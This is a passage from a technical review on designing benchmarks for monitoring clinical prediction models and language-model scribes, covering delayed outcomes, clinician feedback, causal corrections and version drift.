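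The centre can calculate local and pooled sensitivity exactly without full records if each hospital reports how many patients returned and how many of those the model had flagged. Pooled AUROC is harder to calculate because it compares predicted risks between pairs of patients, and local figures include no pairs from different hospitals. For example, two hospitals could each have an AUROC of 0.75 but a lower pooled AUROC if the model overestimated every patient's risk at one of them.

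Sending only alarms loses much more information. Suppose that sensitivity falls by 0.06 at all ten hospitals, and each hospital reports an alarm if its monthly figure is more than two standard errors below normal. The centre raises its own alarm if at least two hospitals report one in the same month. If the hospitals are independent and their estimates are normally distributed, this rule has a 2% chance of a false alarm each month and a 68% chance of detecting the fall. If the hospitals sent counts instead, the centre could apply the limit of two standard errors to the pooled figure, which would raise the chance of detection to 97% with about the same false-alarm rate.

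Rafael-Palou and colleagues measure how widespread a change is with a severity score, the fraction of hospitals whose monitors detect drift at the same time. The score is easy to share and understand, but it gives a hospital with 100 patients the same weight as one with 1,000. It also leaves out shifts too small to trigger a local alarm, even if they occur at every hospital.

The chest X-ray monitor FAMOS keeps records local. Luis and colleagues ran its software inside each of the two NHS trusts, on 898 X-rays at one and 564 at the other, and the software sent only summary results to a central dashboard. Results appeared about 20 seconds after an X-ray entered the system. This is good evidence that the technical setup works, but not that FAMOS detects failures, because nobody injected a change or checked the products' accuracy.

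At each trust, four readers each reviewed 180 X-rays over ten sessions. At the second trust, estimated agreement with the AI rose from about 70% at the start to 83% by the tenth session. No individual reader crossed a control limit at either trust. The readers at the first trust were mostly experienced radiographers with time set aside for the task, while those at the second were trainee radiologists who fitted it around clinical work. The difference between the trusts may come from experience or workload. A simulation could vary experience and workload separately, which a comparison of two real hospitals can't do.

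The second trust's input and output results are missing because the platform deleted the raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them. Luis and colleagues recommend longer storage. If the platform ran a 30-day readmission model with the same setting, it would delete each prediction just as the outcome became known, and the monitor could never calculate sensitivity. A benchmark scenario should therefore include each hospital's storage period and withhold records from the monitor once that period ends.

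FAMOS is a commercial product made by Newton's Tree, which is listed among the paper's affiliations. The company's entry on a UK government website, *Newton’s Tree’s Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS)*, describes it as a dashboard for monitoring AI products in real time. An outside team could test such a system without access to patient records by sending the benchmark's code to each hospital and collecting only the onset dates and alarms.

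## Simulating late outcomes and clinicians who act on predictions

Outcomes can arrive weeks after a prediction, and follow-up care prompted by the model may have changed them. A benchmark that gives a monitor every outcome immediately, unaffected by that care, is much easier than monitoring in a hospital.

### Two times for every record

The designer should store when the model made each prediction and when its outcome becomes available to the monitor. The gap between these times is the label delay, which *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) calls verification latency. An outcome that never arrives has an infinite delay.

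Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, express the rule for releasing outcomes as

O(k, t) = 1 if k + Δ(k) ≤ t and A(k) = 1, and 0 otherwise

Here k is the time of the prediction, Δ(k) is its label delay, and A(k) is 1 if anyone ever supplies the outcome. The monitor may use the outcome at time t only if O(k, t) is 1. The table applies this rule to four patients discharged on 1 March.

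| Patient | What happens | Outcome available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Returns on 9 March; staff code the new stay on 12 March | 12 March |
| B | Does not return | 31 March |
| C | Returns to another hospital on 20 March; linked records arrive on 1 June | 31 March as "did not return", corrected on 1 June |
| D | Moves abroad | Never |

Patient C needs two entries, because the monitor should see the wrong outcome until June.

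Patients A and B have different delays because a return is known within days, while a non-return takes the full 30 days to confirm. Suppose 60 of the 100 returning patients come back within 15 days, and the model flagged 36 of them. A monitor that calculated PPV from outcomes known by day 15 would get 36/36, or 1.00, because no non-returns have been confirmed yet. Prati and de Faria warn that outcomes confirmed early are a biased sample in such cases. The monitor can avoid this problem by waiting until 30 days after the last discharge in a given period.

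A recorded outcome may also differ from the true one. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compared laboratory measurements with diagnosis codes from the following five years. The codes were a reasonable substitute for measured diabetes but a poor one for measured anaemia. A model trained on measured anaemia had an AUROC 0.08 higher than one trained on later diagnoses when both were tested against blood measurements, but 0.06 lower when both were tested against later diagnoses. If doctors began to diagnose anaemia sooner, a monitor that relied on codes could therefore detect a change in performance even though neither the disease nor the model had changed. Where records include both codes and measurements, the designer should give the monitor the codes and use the measurements to decide whether a change was harmful.

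### The delay experiment

Lafrance and colleagues tested four label delays in their 20-step simulation of people who become less likely to seek mental health treatment. They assumed 300 new people a day and 500 per step, so each step lasted about 1.7 days. The monitor raised an alarm when precision (PPV) fell more than 0.05 below its starting value.

| Label delay | Delay in steps | First alarm |
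|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Step 6 |
| One week | 4 | Step 10 |
| One month | 18 | None by step 20 |
| One year | 219 | None by step 20 |

The one-week delay postponed the first alarm by exactly one week. With a one-month delay, the same alarm would have come at step 24, but the simulation ended at step 20, after about 33 days. The alarm therefore could not have appeared under either of the two longest delays. The missing alarms mainly reflect the length of the simulation, although Lafrance and colleagues present them as a limitation of monitors that need outcomes.

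The alarm at step 6 may also have been partly due to chance. Precision fell to 0.68 at that step but recovered to about 0.74 for the next three steps, and the alarm did not go off again until step 10.

A simulation should continue after the last change begins for at least the label delay plus the time a good monitor needs to detect the change. In a 36-month simulation with a one-year delay, a change that began in month 13 would first appear in the outcomes in month 25. A change that began in month 30 would not appear before the simulation ended, so the benchmark should not count it as missed.

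### Outcomes for only some patients

Staff sometimes check the outcomes of flagged patients more often than those of other patients. Suppose a hospital can learn which patients returned only by phoning them. Nurses call all 150 flagged patients but only 85 of the other 850. They find all 60 flagged patients who returned and, on average, 4 of the 40 returning patients whom the model missed. Among the patients called, the model's sensitivity is 60/64, or 0.94, but its true value is 60/100, or 0.60.

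If the nurses chose the 85 at random, the monitor can correct for this by counting each of them as ten patients. The 4 missed returns then count as 40, and estimated sensitivity is 0.60. But this estimate is noisy. It would be 0.75 if the nurses happened to find 2 missed returns, and 0.50 if they found 6. If the nurses called no unflagged patients, the monitor could still calculate PPV but not sensitivity.

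Each scenario should therefore state whether the chance of checking an outcome is the same for everyone or depends on the model's prediction. Prati and de Faria also combine the two approaches. Their example is a lender that sees the outcome of every loan it approves and checks a random share of the applications it rejects.

The label delay can depend on the prediction too. *A Clinical AI-Based System (MoodMon) for Affective Disorders* describes a system in which psychiatrists assessed patients every three months and after each alert. An episode that the system missed could go unrecorded until the next scheduled visit, so recent data would contain too few missed episodes and sensitivity would look too high. The psychiatrists also knew about the alert they were judging, so the project trained them and held regular meetings to reduce confirmation bias.

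### A budget for expert labels

If outcomes require expert review, a scenario should set how many labels are available per month, how long the experts take, and whether unused labels carry over. Every monitor should get the same label budget, and the designer should try several budgets, because a monitor that does well with 500 labels a month may be useless with 50.

The choice of which patients to call also affects how precisely a monitor can estimate sensitivity. With 100 telephone calls a month, a random sample of discharges includes about 10 returning patients, and the standard error of sensitivity is about 0.155. Calling 20 flagged and 80 unflagged patients, and weighting the results, lowers it to about 0.14. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) develops this kind of sampling to estimate a classifier's error rate as precisely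 as possible from a fixed number of labels. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) instead studies monitors that choose cases to label as they go, and evaluates them by detection delay. Detection delay is closer to what a benchmark needs to measure, because a precise monthly estimate may still come too late.

Prati and de Faria calculate how far back a monitor must look to have a good chance of seeing even one verified case. If the label delay is constant and staff check outcomes at random, the window must contain at least

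W = Δ + ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − pb)

patients. Here Δ is the delay, counted in patients, p is the share of patients with the outcome, b is the share whose outcomes staff check, and δ is the accepted chance of finding no case. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one returning patient, 29 discharges are enough if all outcomes arrive at once. With a 30-day delay and checks on 5% of patients, the window needs about 1,600 discharges, or seven weeks at one hospital. Estimating sensitivity takes many more.

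The formula assumes that cases arrive independently, so it can be badly wrong in an outbreak. When Prati and de Faria simulated rare cases that came in bursts, 57.6% of windows contained no cases, although the formula predicted less than 1%. A benchmark for an infectious disease should preserve these bursts.

### Monitors that do not wait for outcomes

A monitor can use substitute signals until outcomes arrive. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, lists seven kinds:

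- shifts in the model's scores
- shifts in its inputs
- the model's own uncertainty
- disagreement between models
- operational signals, such as complaints and overridden decisions
- outcomes that happen to arrive early
- approximate labels from other sources

Solozobov tested the first three on about 590,000 online transactions, some of them fraudulent. Five 30-day windows with injected changes followed a 30-day reference period. The signals fed into a score from 0 to 1, and a change counted as detected if it lowered the score by more than 0.05 compared with the same window without the change. Without any injected change, the model's F1 in the last window was 0.142.

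| Injected change | Windows with a detected change | F1 in the last window |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to three inputs | 5 of 5 | 0.123 |
| Noise and flipped labels | 5 of 5 | 0.041 |
| Fraud relabelled as legitimate, inputs untouched | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |

The signals could not detect the most damaging change, the relabelling, because it altered neither the inputs nor the model's scores. They detected the added noise in the first window, but F1 there was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it, so a performance monitor based on these signals would have raised a false alarm.

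Even the perfect detection rates are hard to apply, because a hospital has no copy of itself without the change to compare against. A fixed limit would not solve this, because the score fell below Solozobov's lower limit of 0.5 in the fourth window even with no injected change. It fell because half of its weight depends on how recent and complete the outcomes are. Solozobov counts this as correct because the evidence had become out of date, but it would be a false alarm for a monitor meant to detect harmful changes. Solozobov recommends regular checks against true outcomes, and the results support that, although fraud data can't show how often the problem would arise in hospitals.

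Prati and de Faria instead use the model's predicted probability in place of each missing outcome, after recalibrating it on the outcomes received so far. In the readmission example, 150 flagged patients with an average predicted risk of 40% would count as 60 returns. If the link between inputs and outcome has just weakened and only 50 will return, estimated PPV stays at 0.40 until the real outcomes arrive. The method is therefore better suited to estimating current performance in stable periods than to detecting a sudden decline. In their tests, it recovered sensitivity on some real datasets but only partly corrected PPV, specificity and F1.

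### How successful follow-up makes a model look worse

A model's predictions can change the outcomes used to judge it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives readmission as an example of a self-negating prediction, because a high predicted risk triggers care that prevents the patient from being readmitted.

Suppose 80% of flagged patients receive follow-up that prevents half of their readmissions. Of the 60 flagged patients who would have been readmitted, 48 receive follow-up and 24 of those stay out of hospital. The table compares this with a real fall in sensitivity to 0.45.

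| One hospital, one month | Returned | Flagged | Flagged and returned | PPV | Sensitivity | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No follow-up | 100 | 150 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.953 |
| Follow-up, model unchanged | 76 | 150 | 36 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.953 |
| Worse model, no follow-up | 100 | 150 | 45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.935 |

Observed sensitivity is nearly the same in the last two rows, and observed PPV is lower for the good model than for the bad one. A monitor that tracks either measure could raise an alarm because the follow-up works. NPV distinguishes the two cases. It falls to 0.935 if the model misses more returning patients, but stays at 0.953 if the model is unchanged, because follow-up doesn't affect unflagged patients.

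But NPV is a weaker signal. The fall to 0.935 is about 2.4 standard errors in one month, compared with 3.1 for the real fall in sensitivity. NPV also depends on how common readmission is. If sensitivity fell to 0.45 while the number of returning patients fell from 100 to 73, the model would still miss about 40 of them, and NPV would not change.

The argument for NPV also assumes that predictions affect care only through flags. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* found five ways in which hospitals present predictions: pop-up alerts, displays such as dashboards, lists of high-risk patients, linked treatment orders and messages to care teams. If a dashboard shows every patient's score, clinicians may also help patients just below the threshold. Suppose the worse model misses 55 patients who would be readmitted, and clinicians who see the scores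 prevent 15 of those readmissions. NPV then returns to 0.953 and no longer shows the model's decline.

Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a model that predicts death and leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. Suppose it flags 100 patients, of whom 50 would die even with full treatment. If 20 of the others die because doctors withdrew treatment, observed PPV rises from 0.50 to 0.70.

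### Adding feedback to stored records

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulate interventions with a simple procedure that also works for a replay. When the model flags a patient who received no intervention, they add one with a set probability. If that patient had the bad outcome, they remove the outcome with a second probability. For a published model based on health records, the observed AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24 as both probabilities rose to 1, although the model's predictions had not changed.

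For the readmission example, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.50. The designer keeps two outcomes for each patient, one with the simulated follow-up and one without. The monitor receives the first, and the designer uses the second to decide whether the model has really got worse. This works only if the stored records date from before the model was in use, since later records already contain its effects.

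The benchmark's harmless changes should include the point at which staff first see the model's outputs. Some hospitals first run a model with its outputs hidden, which *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine* calls silent deployment, and this provides reference data without feedback. If staff at one hospital start to see the flags in month 4, observed sensitivity falls from 0.60 to 0.47, and a monitor that ignores feedback will probably raise an alarm within a few months. A monitor that takes its reference data from month 4 onwards avoids that alarm, but it may raise one later if clinicians start acting on more or fewer of the flags.

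### Correcting the measures

Ansari and colleagues also propose a way to recover the model's true performance. Let D be the observed outcome, A a flag and "not A" no flag. CE(M) is the causal effect of the model on the outcome rate, so it is negative if the model prevents readmissions. The formulas are:

PPV = P(D | A) − CE(M) / P(A)

Sensitivity = 1 − P(D | not A) P(not A) / (P(D) − CE(M))

Specificity = (P(not A) − P(D | not A) P(not A)) / (1 − P(D) + CE(M))

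NPV = 1 − P(D | not A)

The model in the example prevents 24 readmissions per 1,000 discharges, so CE(M) is −0.024. Corrected PPV is 0.24 + 0.024/0.15, or 0.40, and corrected sensitivity is 1 − 0.040/(0.076 + 0.024), or 0.60.

A real hospital has to estimate CE(M), because it can't observe which readmissions it prevented. Ansari and colleagues multiply the average effect of the intervention on treated patients by the share of patients treated, then subtract the same product for the period before the model. In the example, nobody received follow-up before the model was introduced. Now 120 patients in every 1,000 do, and it lowers their average risk by 0.20, so CE(M) is −0.20 × 0.12, or −0.024. If the hospital wrongly estimated the effect as −0.10, corrected PPV would be 0.32 and corrected sensitivity 0.55, and the model would wrongly appear to have got worse.

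The estimate needs data on everything that affects both who receives the intervention and who has the outcome. If nurses follow up mainly with frail patients and the records don't include frailty, follow-up will look less effective than it is. The method also requires a yes-or-no outcome, a single prediction per patient or stay, and a model that influences care only through flags.

Ansari and colleagues tested the formulas on 1,000,000 simulated patients and 100 clinicians in four scenarios, ranging from a new intervention introduced with the model to an existing one that another tool was also promoting. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, observed sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and observed PPV about 65% below. The corrected figures were close to the true values in all four scenarios.

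This is good evidence that the formulas work when their assumptions hold, but the simulation leaves out the hardest cases. Clinicians' private knowledge affects the outcomes, but its weight in treatment decisions is zero in every scenario, so nothing unmeasured influences both treatment and outcome. In two scenarios, clinicians are also less likely to treat unflagged patients, which conflicts with the assumption that these patients are unaffected.

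The simulated model also never gets worse, which matters most in the scenario with another tool. There the correction replaces the current rate of bad outcomes among unflagged patients with the rate from before deployment. If the readmission model's true sensitivity fell to 0.45, unflagged returns would rise from 40 to 55, but the formula would still use 40 and give the original sensitivity of 0.60, completely hiding the decline. A benchmark should therefore test such corrections with a harmful change and feedback at the same time.

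### Six monitoring procedures compared

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) tests monitors in a simulation that includes both late outcomes and clinicians who act on predictions. The simulated model predicts a patient's risk of readmission with and without a follow-up appointment within five days. The paper considers six monitoring procedures, all based on CUSUM charts, one for each combination of three criteria for acceptable performance and two sources of data.

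| Criterion | Clinicians choose the treatment | Treatment is randomised |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Average PPV and NPV stay above set limits | All relevant causes measured, some chance of either treatment for every patient, and a preliminary study of treatment habits | Some chance of either treatment for every patient |
| 2. The same within each patient group | As above | As above |
| 3. Predicted risks are not too extreme in any group | All relevant causes measured | No further assumption |

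The procedures for the first two criteria weight each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment received. In the running example, 30 of the 150 flagged patients get no follow-up, and 12 of them return. Each had a 20% chance of getting no follow-up, so each counts five times, which gives the correct total of 60 returns. If nurses skipped patients who looked healthy and only 6 of the 30 returned, the same calculation would give 30, and estimated PPV would be 0.20 instead of 0.40. If nearly every flagged patient received follow-up, the estimate would depend on a handful of people with very large weights. Feng and colleagues point out that this is more likely when the model is accurate.

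The simulation introduced a sudden change at patient 500. Its 12 versions differed in which treatment and which patients the change affected, and in whether the risk shifted by 10 or 20 percentage points. The researchers set the alarm limits to give a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. They also ran a naïve monitor that ignored feedback.

The naïve monitor was the fastest to detect a change that affected everyone, but one of the slowest in some other settings. Its speed was partly due to feedback, which had already lowered observed PPV before the change began. Feng and colleagues warn that ignoring feedback can raise the false-alarm rate and reduce power, the chance of detecting a real change. Among the procedures that adjusted for feedback, those using criterion 3 consistently had the most power, especially when the change was small or affected few patients. The ranking of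 the other two criteria depended on how widespread the change was and whether it fell within a known group.

Randomising the treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected patients without follow-up. Fewer patients go without follow-up under randomisation than when clinicians choose the treatment, so there are fewer of them to learn from. For criterion 3, the data source made little difference, and Feng and colleagues conclude that using this criterion without randomising is reasonable.

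That conclusion may depend on the simulated changes. Every change moved the true risks towards 50%, which made the predictions too extreme, and criterion 3 specifically tests for this error. The simulation also assumed that the hospital knew its clinicians' treatment habits precisely, which makes the first two criteria look better than they should when clinicians choose treatments. The paper plots power and false alarms as curves and ranks the procedures in words, so the ranking is easier to reuse than the size of the differences.

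### Withholding predictions or adjusting for them

A hospital can also measure the model's performance directly by hiding its flags for randomly chosen patients, whereas Feng and colleagues' study randomised the treatment itself. Hiding flags requires no assumptions about why clinicians treat some patients and not others. Ansari and colleagues object that hiding a model's output may put patients at risk once the model is part of normal care.

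In the running example, if each hospital hides 10% of its flags, 15 patients a month at each hospital go without follow-up that most of them would have received. On average, six of them are readmitted instead of 3.6. Across ten hospitals, this means 24 extra readmissions a month, or 864 over 36 months. The hidden flags let the ten hospitals together estimate the model's PPV each month with a standard error of 0.04. At a single hospital the standard error is 0.13, too large to detect a fall from 0.40 to 0.30 quickly.

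A short trial is easier to justify if the question is only whether feedback exists. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, estimate how many patients each group needs when predictions are assigned at random:

N = χ² × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

Here α₀ and α₁ are the outcome rates in the two groups, and χ² is 3.841 for a 5% significance level. Among patients the model would flag, 40% return if the flag is hidden and 24% if it is shown, so N is 66. That gives only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect, and doubling the number of patients raises it to about 80%. One hospital would need about two months.

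Smaller effects take far longer to detect. If follow-up prevented only 5% of readmissions, each group would need more than 7,000 patients. Gower-Winter and Krempl call such cases regions of indistinguishability. Failing to detect the effect would hardly matter here, because it would lower observed sensitivity only from 0.60 to 0.59.

Causal adjustment is usually the better choice for continuous monitoring, since it denies nobody care. Its main weakness is that the hospital can't check whether it has measured everything that matters. A lottery may be a reasonable compromise where follow-up is scarce. If a hospital has 120 places for 150 flagged patients, 30 will go without anyway, and drawing lots creates a random comparison group without reducing the number who get follow-up. But clinicians can then no longer give the places to the patients who would benefit most. A benchmark should include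 all three arrangements and report the extra readmissions alongside detection delay, because a monitor that hides more flags will otherwise seem better than it is.

### Parameters for simulated clinicians

The table lists what a scenario should specify about clinicians.

| Parameter | Value in the example | What happens if it changes |
|---|---|---|
| How predictions appear | Flags only | Visible scores also affect unflagged patients |
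| Follow-up for flagged patients | 80% | More follow-up lowers observed PPV and sensitivity |
| Follow-up for unflagged patients | None | More follow-up raises NPV |
| Effect of follow-up | Prevents half of readmissions | A stronger effect makes the model look worse |
| Knowledge the model lacks | None | Causal adjustment becomes biased |
| Places for follow-up | Unlimited | Extra flags reduce the share of flagged patients treated |
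| Differences between clinicians | None | Staff changes can look like drift |
| Trust over time | Constant | Observed performance changes although the model does not |

Few measurements exist of how often clinicians follow algorithmic recommendations. In *Implementation of Clinical Algorithms in Complex Wound Care*, a pilot study, nurses followed 85.3% of treatment recommendations in complete monitoring sessions and 90.3% in partial ones. These rates are probably near the upper end of the realistic range, because staff in a short pilot may be unusually attentive. Ansari and colleagues let the probability of using the alerts vary between clinicians, with a standard deviation of 0.1. They give the average probability as 0.80 in one passage and 0.65 in another, so a benchmark should try both.

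Simulated clinicians' trust in the model should vary over time. In the FAMOS study, readers at one hospital trust agreed with the AI more often by the tenth session, and in Feng and colleagues' causal model, treatment decisions can depend on the algorithm's recent performance. But when follow-up prevents the predicted outcome, a correct flag looks like a false positive. Successful follow-up therefore lowers the observed PPV, and clinicians who judge the model by that figure may lose trust in it.

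Suppose the share of flagged patients who receive follow-up each month is twice the PPV observed the month before. This rule is artificial, but it shows how changes in clinicians' trust alone can make measured performance fluctuate.

| Month | Flagged patients with follow-up | Observed PPV | Observed sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 48% | 0.30 | 0.53 |
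| 4 | 61% | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 56% | 0.29 | 0.52 |

True sensitivity is 0.60 throughout.

A change in clinicians' trust can also hide a real decline in the model's performance. Suppose that true sensitivity falls from 0.60 to 0.50, clinicians notice more mistakes, and the share of flagged patients with follow-up drops from 80% to 20%. The model now correctly flags 50 returning patients, and follow-up prevents 5 of their readmissions. Observed sensitivity is 45/95, or 0.47, the same as before the decline, and observed PPV rises from 0.24 to 0.30. NPV falls from 0.953 to 0.941, but that drop is only about 1.6 standard errors with one month of data, so even a monitor that tracks NPV would probably need several months to detect it.

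## Simulating deployments of language models

The readmission model estimates each patient's risk of returning, and a month later the hospital knows who returned. But when a language model drafts notes, summarises records or answers clinicians' questions, usually no later event shows whether the text was right. Suppose the ten hospitals also use a language model to draft a discharge summary for each of their 1,000 patients a month. Two good summaries of the same stay may share hardly any sentences, and a summary can leave out an allergy even if everything in it is accurate.

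Clinicians' notes are a poor reference for grading drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham et al., 2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The standard was strict, since even a good short note leaves out some facts, but a benchmark that treated these notes as correct would penalise accurate drafts.

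The model can also change without any retraining at the hospital. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several kinds of modification, including fine-tuning, compression and edits to the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request. Hospitals may not know about these changes. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes, which draft notes from consultations, and found that none gave a version identifier. Yet *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of healthcare agents built on language models and found that about 98% had no way to detect or correct drift.

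### Monitoring a skill instead of a task

One language model may serve dozens of tasks, each with too few checked outputs for its own monitor. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes capability-based monitoring, which pools signals from tasks that use the same model and the same skill, such as summarising, translating or extracting information. In the paper's example, a hospital uses a model for summaries of hospital stays, consultation notes and discharge instructions. Each task shows a few cases of missing information, but a clear pattern appears only in the pooled data, and the hospital traces it to inputs above a certain length.

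This case is hypothetical, and the paper has no deployment data. But the statistical argument is sound and follows the rule for pooling hospitals. Suppose clinicians check 200 outputs a month from each of the three tasks, and the share with missing information rises from 2% to 4%.

| Tasks affected | Shift in an affected task, in standard errors | Pooled shift, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
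| 2 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

Pooling helps if at least two of the three tasks get worse together. The proposal leaves open how often that happens. A benchmark can help by including failures that affect one task, several tasks or all of them. Kellogg and colleagues keep separate monitoring for the riskiest uses, such as treatment recommendations that no clinician checks.

They also suggest two levels of review, in which software screens every output and people examine the flagged ones. As with the phone calls to discharged patients, the reviewers also need a random sample of unflagged outputs.

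In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (November 2026), Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues divide monitoring after release between the developer, who tracks drift and system stability, and the hospital, which checks safety in its own workflow. They think tracking complaints and serious incidents is not enough, partly because users keep changing their prompts as they gain experience. They would eventually like to track health outcomes too, but warn that this may not be possible because organisations store their data separately. The paper, most of whose authors work for Google, proposes a framework and reports no results from monitoring a deployed product.

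The developer knows when the model changed, and the hospital sees how clinicians edit the model's drafts. A monitor run by one party may lack the other's information, so a benchmark should test each monitor with and without the version dates.

### How clinical text changes between versions

The best evidence from a live system comes from an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) studied a model update in the rheumatology department on 25 February 2026. The vendor disclosed only the date of the update. The study compared clinicians' edits to 300 drafts from the 60 days before the update with their edits to 190 drafts from the 60 days after. A language model proposed yes-or-no questions about the drafts and edits, then answered them for each note. The table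 shows the average share of notes with the answer "yes".

| Subject of the questions | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded content, or its removal | 46 | 79% | 60% |
| Missing or corrected clinical details | 21 | 56% | 61% |
| Missing or corrected non-clinical details | 5 | 51% | 67% |

The new drafts apparently contained less clutter, and rheumatologists reported better structure. But clinicians made clinical corrections no less often. The drafts may have had slightly more clinical errors, or clinicians may have noticed more of them because they had less clutter to delete. The differences are probably exaggerated, because the procedure picked questions whose answers had shifted. There was also no comparison department without the update.

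The researchers used the same notes to test monitors. Some monitors looked for a kind of change fixed in advance. Others guessed from the notes so far what had changed, tested the guess on the next note, and accumulated evidence of a change whenever that note supported the guess. These detected the update substantially faster. However, this is only one test case, because every run used the same 490 notes and the same update. The researchers checked for false alarms on restaurant reviews and bird photographs, so they did not measure how often the monitors would raise false alarms on clinical notes.

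Running the same cases through every version makes the versions easier to compare. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of seven versions of Hyperscribe, an AI scribe from Canvas Medical. Several of the researchers work at the company. Clinicians wrote scoring criteria for 823 cases, and each version produced ten notes per case. The first four versions differed mainly in prompts and output structure, and their median scores were between 83.3% and 84.0%. The last three used newer underlying models and had median scores between 94.3% and 94.8%.

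The scores of the weaker notes changed even when the median did not, so a monitor that tracked only the median would have missed the change. Over the first four versions, the 25th-percentile score went from 54.2% to 50.7%, 50.0% and then 58.5%. Generating and scoring the notes cost about $3,600 per version, which is affordable for a benchmark, but clinicians spent 919 hours on the scoring criteria.

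Two smaller studies put fixed questions to general chatbots:

- *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* gave GPT-4 191 questions from UK medical licensing papers in June 2023 and December 2024. Accuracy rose from 88.0% to 93.7% with answer options and from 68.1% to 81.7% without them. The abstract gives a p-value of 1.00 for the second, larger rise, which can't be right for a net gain of about 26 questions.
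- *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* put 12 scenarios to three chatbots in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some changes brought the answers closer to guidelines and others moved them further away.

Chatbots can also give different answers to the same question on the same day, so the thyroid figures reflect both version changes and this randomness. A benchmark should run every input several times on each version. The exam results also complicate pooling, because the same updates had very different effects on two forms of the same questions.

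### Five events to simulate

Stored drafts can't show what another version would have written, so the designer has to generate the text again for each version or setting from the original inputs, such as transcripts and records. Saving all of these outputs in advance keeps the benchmark usable if a vendor withdraws a model.

| Event | How to simulate it | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Switch from the old version's drafts to the new version's on a set date | Some measures may improve while others get worse |
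| Edited system prompt | Keep the model and add an instruction, such as a length limit | The average draft may stay the same while the worst ones deteriorate |
| Changed note template | Keep the facts and change the headings and their order | The text looks different, but the change is harmless if no facts are lost |
| Stale retrieval source | Stop updating the documents that the model searches before it answers | Only answers about revised guidance become wrong |
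| New user group | Add requests from another profession or specialty | The questions change, but the model does not |

A simulation of a stale source needs two dates, one for when the source stops updating and one for when answers first become out of date. If a hospital's guideline library stops updating in month 13 and a guideline changes in month 16, the fault begins in month 13 but no answer is out of date until month 16. If 2% of 1,000 monthly questions concern the revised advice, 20 answers a month are affected, and a reviewer who checks 100 random answers will see about two of them. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) offers a way to build questions about revised advice. It pairs old and new recommendations from successive guidelines, covers 12 kinds of revision, and tests models with and without the updated evidence.

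New users may arrive all at once, but existing users change their prompts gradually. The designer can simulate the gradual change by replacing a growing share of long, careful requests with short ones. A resulting loss of quality counts as harmful even though the vendor changed nothing.

The designer can also make very small changes to an open model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) introduces TinyChange, a benchmark that makes such changes by fine-tuning the model, adding random noise or removing weights. The paper's detection method can detect a single step of fine-tuning. This sensitivity is impressive for a test of whether the model changed, but most changes this small probably make no difference to a discharge summary, so a performance monitor should not flag them.

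### Planting errors in notes

Version changes show how real text shifts, but nobody knows exactly how many errors each version makes. Planted errors solve this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* provides 500 pairs of notes that are identical except for one error. Fox and colleagues built them as follows:

1. Extract a list of facts from the transcript, without looking at the existing note, and have other models check it.
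2. Correct the note until it agrees with the list. This is the clean version.
3. Grade each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral, using written rules.
4. Remove one fact, add a false one or alter one.
5. Check that the error is really there and that the note still reads naturally.

Models agreed more on severity when given the written rules. Two models working without the rules barely agreed beyond chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement), while a different pair that had them reached 0.66. Where the two disagreed, the benchmark used the lower grade.

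Removing a fact completely is hard because notes can mention it more than once. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every mention of a fact passed the check. If a designer deletes "allergic to penicillin" from the allergy list but leaves it in the history, the error is milder and harder to detect. The record of each planted error should therefore include its type, its severity and how much of the fact remains elsewhere in the notes.

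To simulate a decline, the designer raises the share of summaries with a planted error, for example from 10% to 20% starting in month 13. Most of the drafts should be clean versions, because unchecked drafts would bring in many errors that the designer did not plant. *One note in three* found at least one verified error in 31.3% of 565 scribe notes.

### What automated graders can detect

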